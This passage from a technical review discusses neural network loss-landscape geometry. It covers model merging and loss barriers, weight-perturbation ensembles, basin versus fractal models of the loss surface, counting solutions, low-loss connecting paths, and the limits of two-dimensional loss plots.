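The differences θᵢ − θ₀ are called task vectors. When the models have learned different tasks, people often add the task vectors with a scale other than 1/k. Crisostomi shows that under standard assumptions a task vector resembles a gradient of the task's loss at the shared starting point, which helps explain why adding several of them can work and why it has limits.

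The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a shared pretrained start the most important factor in keeping the loss low between fine-tuned models, partly because models fine-tuned from one checkpoint end closer together. For a given negative curvature, halving the distance between two nearby models divides the loss barrier between them by four. Models pretrained separately lack this advantage, and the method in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* has to align their weights before interpolating.

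Distance is a poor test of whether two models will merge. The ResNet-50s transferred to CIFAR-100 were about 68 apart and had almost no barrier. Kwok and colleagues found almost no correlation between distance and barrier among BERT models fine-tuned on QNLI, though they found a clearer one for OLMo-1B. Measuring the barrier directly takes only a few evaluations and no training.

A low barrier after one perturbation also doesn't guarantee that models will merge well, because the models people merge have usually been trained on different batches, and often on different data. Neyshabur and colleagues' results cover image models trained on different batches. For text classifiers, Juneja and colleagues suggest that barriers between clusters may explain earlier reports that weight averaging works less well for text than for images. Training the head first should make merging easier but the models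 somewhat less varied.

### Perturbing models on purpose

Ensembles, unlike merges, benefit from differences between the networks. Fine-tuned copies start from the same weights and tend to stay similar, so Kwok and colleagues tried perturbing them.

Perturbing the vision transformers on CIFAR-100 produced different representations, but unlike in ResNet-20s trained from scratch, greater differences didn't come with higher ensemble accuracy. Kwok and colleagues suggest this may be because ensembling and averaging sometimes perform about equally well. They leave open which perturbations reliably help, if any do. A perturbation can also make a network different by making it slightly worse, and an ensemble has to make up for that loss before it gains anything.

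Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tried a simpler approach on much larger models. They added Gaussian noise to pretrained language models and did no further training at all. For a model with weights θ and a test score s, they define the solution density as the probability that noise ε improves the score by at least m:

δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, this probability rose with model size. Across seven tasks, a perturbation that improved performance on one task often reduced it on another, and this specialisation also increased with size.

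Gan and Isola's method perturbs a pretrained model's weights to make many copies, scores each copy on a small training set, and has the best ones vote on the answer to each test question. One experiment used 5,000 copies of a 7-billion-weight model. With 50 voters, the method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement-learning methods on models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights for the same training computation, although answering took 50 times as much computation as with a single model. Part of the gain came from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

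Gan and Isola's result does not contradict Springer and colleagues' finding that noise always does more harm to a longer-trained model, because most perturbations can do harm while a few help with arithmetic. Springer and colleagues measured the average damage to general text prediction in small models, while Gan and Isola counted the random perturbations that improved a single task.

It is less clear that the gains depend on changing the weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reports an experiment that keeps the model frozen and adds a different fixed random offset to its output scores for each voter. This recovered the gains of perturbing all the weights, in language models and in pretrained vision models tested on unfamiliar kinds of images. On strong base models, a majority vote over ordinary random samples did as well when the temperature, which controls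 how varied the samples are, was tuned. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having varied answers to vote on. There may still be useful specialists near the pretrained weights, but a vote among perturbed copies can't establish that.

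## What the branches reveal about the shape of the loss surface

Each branch ends at a set of weights with low loss, so the endpoints of many branches sample the low regions of the loss surface. Measuring the loss along the straight line between two endpoints shows whether a barrier of higher loss lies between them. Repeating this for enough pairs of endpoints would give a rough map of which networks share a basin and how high the barriers between basins are.

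The straight-line test doesn't sort networks into clean groups. For example, the toy loss L = x²y² is zero everywhere on both axes, so the points A = (2, 0), B = (0, 0) and C = (0, 2) all have zero loss. The loss stays at zero along the straight lines from A to B and from B to C, but the line from A to C passes through (1, 1), where the loss is 1. By the test, B shares a basin with both A and C, yet A and C are in different basins. Kwok and colleagues note that a zero barrier is necessary for a convex basin, but that inferring a shared basin from it takes extra assumptions.

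### A collection of basins

Liao and Poggio proposed that the loss surface of an overparametrised network is a collection of basins, each with a flat floor at the lowest possible loss. The sides may be slightly rugged, but the overall shape is regular.

This picture accounts for most of the 2017 observations. After a small or late perturbation, the network stays in its basin and training takes it to a different point on the same floor. A large or very early perturbation moves it into another basin. Averaging the weights of two networks in the same basin gives a network about as good as either, while averaging across basins gives a worse one. In this picture, batch gradient descent never got stuck because the sides of a basin have no local minima.

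Liao and Poggio also use their model to explain why adding noise to the weights almost never lowers the loss. They argue that the region of lower loss has far less volume. Suppose the region below a given loss shrinks by 1% in every direction when that loss drops a little. In 188,810 dimensions, its volume falls to 0.99^188,810 of what it was, or about 10⁻⁸²⁴, so a random step has practically no chance of landing in the smaller region.

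A weaker assumption, that upward curvature outweighs downward curvature, explains the same observation. Small Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in every weight changes the loss on average by about ½s² times the sum of all the curvatures, so the loss rises on average whenever that sum is positive. It would rise even at a saddle with 188,000 directions curving up and 810 curving down equally strongly. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about plots. The curvatures of a random two-dimensional slice are weighted averages of all the curvatures of the full surface, so a slice that looks convex shows only that positive curvature dominates.

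### Walls at every scale

Liao and Poggio also described a rival model, "basin-fractal", which they found more elegant. In it, each basin contains smaller basins, which contain still smaller ones, so there should be walls even between two networks in the same basin, and at every level of error. They found walls only between branches that ended far apart, so they kept the simple model, but they acknowledged that walls in the low areas might be too flat to notice.

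Their main measurement would probably have missed such walls because it tracked the classification error of an averaged network. That error changes only when the predicted label of some image changes, and the loss can rise and fall along a line without that happening.

A better test would measure the loss itself, on a fine grid, between many pairs of late branches made with noise of different sizes. If the surface is a collection of simple basins, the barrier heights should fall into two clusters, one near zero and one well above it. If the surface is fractal, they should spread continuously, with lower barriers between closer pairs. Average barrier heights can't distinguish the two, because the gradual decline that Frankle and colleagues saw as they branched later in training could come from a growing share of pairs with no barrier or from every pair's barrier getting lower.

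The barriers measured since 2017 tend to suggest simple basins. Kwok and colleagues found barriers close to zero between their pretrained ResNet-50s, although their grid of 11 points could miss ripples narrower than a tenth of the line. Di Carlo and colleagues, however, found extra curvature midway between copies whose barrier had already gone, so the loss along such a line has some structure even without a barrier.

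Other researchers have looked for fractal structure directly. Chen, Qu and Gong (2020), in *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, trained a ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10 for 24,000 updates and compared the loss at pairs of points along the path. On a fractal surface the average squared difference in loss grows with the distance r between the points as

(difference in loss)² ∝ r^(2H), with H between 0 and 1.

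One study found that, early in training, the squared difference in loss between points grew as distance to the power 1.8, for distances between 0.4 and 10, and called the surface fractal-like. But 1.8 is much closer to the exponent of 2 for a smooth, even slope, where the difference in loss is proportional to distance, than to the exponent of 1 for a surface as jagged as a random walk. After about update 21,000, the difference no longer depended on distance, and the study concluded that the path had reached a flat region. This is hard to reconcile with the basin-fractal model, which needs walls at low loss too. All the points also came from the optimiser's own path, so the measurement gives little information about the surface on either side.

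Ly and Gong (2025) come closer to what Liao and Poggio had in mind. In *Optimization on multifractal loss landscapes*, they built an artificial two-dimensional surface whose roughness varies from place to place, with large basins that contain clusters of small minima. Losses on the surface range from 0 to 3.2. In one of the smoother basins, the minima had losses between 0.337 and 0.498, and a single contour at 0.5 enclosed them all. The walls between these minima were therefore low, much like the ones Liao and Poggio thought they might have overlooked. Gradient descent on this surface also settled at the edge of stability, as it does in real networks.

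Ly and Gong found a similar mixture of roughness in a real network, a VGG-16, when they computed its loss on two-dimensional slices through its weights after 1, 10 and 20 epochs. Each slice ran in two random directions, on a grid of 257 by 257 points, with sides 2.4 times the length of the weight vector. Neighbouring points were thus about 1% of that length apart, roughly the size of Liao and Poggio's 0.01 S noise, and the edges were further out than any perturbation in the branching experiments. Ly and Gong leave open whether the structure holds in more than two dimensions.

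With ReLU units and a fixed set of images, the loss of an ordinary image classifier is made of smooth pieces, so it can't be fractal at every scale. For the special case of models trained to predict many steps ahead, *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (2025) proves that the number of peaks and dips in the loss between two points grows with the length of the forecast, and that the loss becomes fractal only as that length goes to infinity. For other networks, structure at a few nested scales is more plausible. *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (2022) constructs a tiny network whose loss is the sum of two valleys of very different widths, and attributes this to the network's non-convexity combined with training data that vary on several scales.

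"Fractal" can also describe the boundary between starting points that lead to different solutions, which can be very intricate even when the loss surface is smooth. The loss ¼w⁴ − ½w², a toy model from the work on chaotic training, has minima at 1 and −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, every start between 0 and 1.73 ends at 1. Starts between 1.73 and 2.15 cross zero once and end at −1, and starts between 2.15 and 2.22 cross zero twice and end at 1. The intervals keep alternating between the two minima, each about a sixth as wide as the one before, up to 2.24, beyond which training diverges.

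*Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* reports that the spread in test accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation, as one would expect if boundaries like these ran close to every starting point. The sensitivity of early training is therefore evidence about where paths lead, and the loss itself could still be perfectly smooth.

### Counting the solutions

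Liao and Poggio had a theoretical reason to expect flat floors. Their argument starts by replacing each thresholding unit with a polynomial of degree ℓ, and in their tests a network with polynomial units performed about as well as the ordinary one. The polynomial network's output is a polynomial in the weights, of degree ℓᵈ for d layers. Requiring the right output for each of N images gives N polynomial equations.

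By Bézout's theorem, if there are as many weights as equations, the number of separate solutions is at most the product of the equations' degrees, here ℓ^(Nd). For example, two ellipses are curves of degree 2 and cross in at most 4 points. Weights must be real numbers, so the memo estimates the number of real solutions, using a result by Shub and Smale that gives the square root of the full number, ℓ^(Nd/2). With ℓ = 2, four hidden layers and 50,000 images, this gives the memo's figure of 2^100,000.

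When a network has more weights than it needs to fit the training data, each zero-loss solution should be part of a continuous region of solutions. Minima with a loss above zero are typically isolated points, because setting the gradient to zero gives one equation per weight. This suggests that the loss surface has wide, flat regions at zero loss, which SGD should find more easily than narrow minima.

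The weak premise in Liao and Poggio's argument is that each image gives one equation, which leaves 138,810 spare weights. But a CIFAR-10 classifier gives ten scores per image, one for each class. Fixing all ten takes 500,000 equations for 188,810 weights, and fixing only the differences between them takes 450,000. Either way there are far more equations than unknowns, and such a system usually has no solution. The lowest squared error would then be above zero, and by their reasoning it would be reached at isolated points, apart from symmetries such as rescaling. Liao and Poggio say that similar flat minima probably exist in this case too, but counting equations doesn't support that. One equation per image would be right for a network with a single output, and Kwok and colleagues' ResNet-20, with about a million weights, has enough for ten equations per image.

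In classification, the floor is still flat in training error, because correct labels don't require exact scores. Liao and Poggio's network labelled every training image correctly, and small enough changes to its weights leave all those labels unchanged. The cross-entropy loss slopes very gently across the same region.

The large number of solutions, 2^100,000 or about 10^30,103, also doesn't show that they compute different functions. The hidden units of a single ResNet-50 can be reordered in about 10^55,109 ways without changing the function it computes.

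### Paths around the walls

When the loss rises along the straight line between two networks, a curved or bent path may avoid the rise. On the toy loss x²y², the loss rises to 1 along the line from (2, 0) to (0, 2), but stays at zero on a path through (0, 0). Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) found paths of almost constant low loss between the minima of real networks in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, and concluded that the minima form a single connected region. The rises along these paths were smallest in deep and wide networks. Garipov and colleagues found similar curves in the same year.

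Later work extended the finding to small language models. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of GPT-2 models with about 30 million weights from separate random starts. They aligned the neurons and other symmetries of one model with those of its partner, then trained a third network between the two so that the loss stayed low along the path from each model to it. They did this for AdamW and for Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the strengths of the different directions in each update. The table gives the range of loss barriers across five text datasets.

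| Optimiser | Straight line | Path with one bend |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.26–0.45 | 0.04–0.06 |
| Muon | 0.18–0.43 | 0.01–0.06 |

Another path joined a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon. The losses at its two ends were 3.51 and 3.48, and the loss never exceeded 3.55 at the points checked in between.

Some loss barriers do block every path between two solutions. Zhang and colleagues constructed a problem for a network with two hidden neurons in which AdamW and Muon solutions lie in separate zero-loss regions, and proved that every continuous path from one to the other reaches a loss of at least ½. The two-weight network has the same kind of barrier. Draxler and colleagues likewise say that their explanations hold only for networks with spare capacity.

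Two branches are connected by the path that runs back along one to the point where they split, then forward along the other. Yunis found that the loss is nearly always convex along the line between pairs of updates. A convex function is highest at an end of the line, so the loss on this path should rarely exceed its highest value at any update since the split. If two copies separate when the loss is 0.3, and training goes smoothly from there, the path joins their endpoints without the loss rising much above 0.3, even if the loss is higher on the straight line between them. This limit is not very useful for copies that separate at the start, since the loss there is about 2.3, the value for guessing among ten classes.

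These results suggest that the basins in a map drawn from branches are often parts of one winding valley. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, describes "percolating wide valleys" rather than discrete basins and attributes the valleys to two symmetries, rescaling and the reordering of neurons. These symmetries can't fully explain the valleys, because reordering produces separate copies of a network without connecting them, and Draxler and colleagues infer that there are flat directions beyond those that rescaling provides.

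If almost every pair of networks is connected by some curved low-loss path, testing for such paths can't distinguish early branches from late ones. Frankle and colleagues expected these paths to connect all of their networks, and Kwok and colleagues left them out partly because they may connect most or all minima trivially. Testing the straight line between two networks does distinguish early branches from late ones, and it shows whether the networks can be merged by averaging. A rise in loss along that line may mean only that the low-loss region curves. Differences in neuron order can also cause a rise, though this is less likely between Kwok and colleagues' branches, where aligning the neurons didn't help.

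### Two-dimensional pictures of the paths

Much of the intuition about basins comes from plots, but a flat plot can't accurately show the distances between more than a few branches. Suppose four branches leave one point in unrelated directions and travel equally far. In a space of many dimensions, unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so the endpoints are all about equally far from one another and form a tetrahedron. Depending on the projection, a flat plot may show them as a square or as a triangle with the fourth point in the middle. The triangle makes one branch seem to have stayed near the starting point, even though all four travelled equally far.

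Li and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) in place of Liao and Poggio's MDS. They subtracted the final weights from the weights at each epoch, found the two directions with the most variation, and drew the path on the plane through the final network in those directions. Every point on the plane is a set of weights, so they could compute the loss there and draw contours under the path. MDS on cosine distances doesn't produce such a plane, so the space between points on Liao and Poggio's plots doesn't correspond to any network. Their plots do show the measured training error of actual networks, printed at the points. In a PCA plot, the contours under a checkpoint give the loss of its projection onto the plane, which may be quite different from the loss of the checkpoint itself.

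Li and colleagues' two directions captured 40% to 90% of the variation, which they explained by large, nearly convex regions in the loss surface. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's result weakens that explanation, because a random walk with no loss surface gives a figure in the same range. In a long random walk in very many dimensions, the k-th direction captures 6/(π²k²) of the spread, so the first captures 61% and the second 15%, or 76% together. The plots also show the path turning along the contours late in training and seeming to orbit the solution. Noise alone could produce this orbit, since Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed that a random walk in a high-dimensional bowl stays at a fixed distance from the centre instead of drifting back to it.

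The choice of plane matters even more when researchers can search for one. *Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a search for planes on which the loss of a small convolutional network forms a chosen picture. The search succeeded for every pattern of adequate size that the researchers tried. *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a similar search along single lines, which found curves with several basins. Neither search measured how common such slices are, but both show that one striking slice is poor evidence about the whole surface.

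### Where the optimiser didn't go

Liao and Poggio wrote that training for long enough with a small enough learning rate always reached zero classification error, and that the basins seemed to have no local minima. They observed only that none of their runs got stuck. The runs used one small network, started from ordinary random weights, and followed the gradient downhill, so they could only reveal local minima that lie on such paths.

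Li and colleagues' plots suggest why the paths might miss the difficult areas. Around a trained ResNet, the loss surface was nearly convex over a wide region, up to a loss of 4 or more, and rougher beyond it. A randomly initialised network usually starts below 2.5, so it may start inside the smooth region and never leave it. In deep networks without shortcut connections, the smooth region was much smaller, and SGD couldn't train a 156-layer version at all, even with very low learning rates. Li and colleagues also cite toy problems that other researchers built to have bad local minima.

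The branches also leave out low-loss regions that the optimiser rarely reaches. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that solutions with poor performance on new data exist, but that optimisers tend to miss them because good solutions occupy a larger volume. Branches therefore sample regions roughly in proportion to how easily training finds them.

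Late branches are an even narrower sample, because they all start from one point on a run that was already going well. They are better suited to measuring the loss surface around that point. Kwok and colleagues perturb the weights at such a point in many directions and by many sizes, and aim to estimate the size and shape of the region from which training still leads to the same basin.

Branches can't check the enormous counts of solutions either. Suppose 100 early branches all ended in different basins. If every basin were equally likely, it would take about 1,650 of them to give even a 5% chance that none of the 4,950 pairs of branches shared a basin. The experiment would therefore rule out much smaller numbers, but it couldn't distinguish 10,000 basins from 2^100,000.
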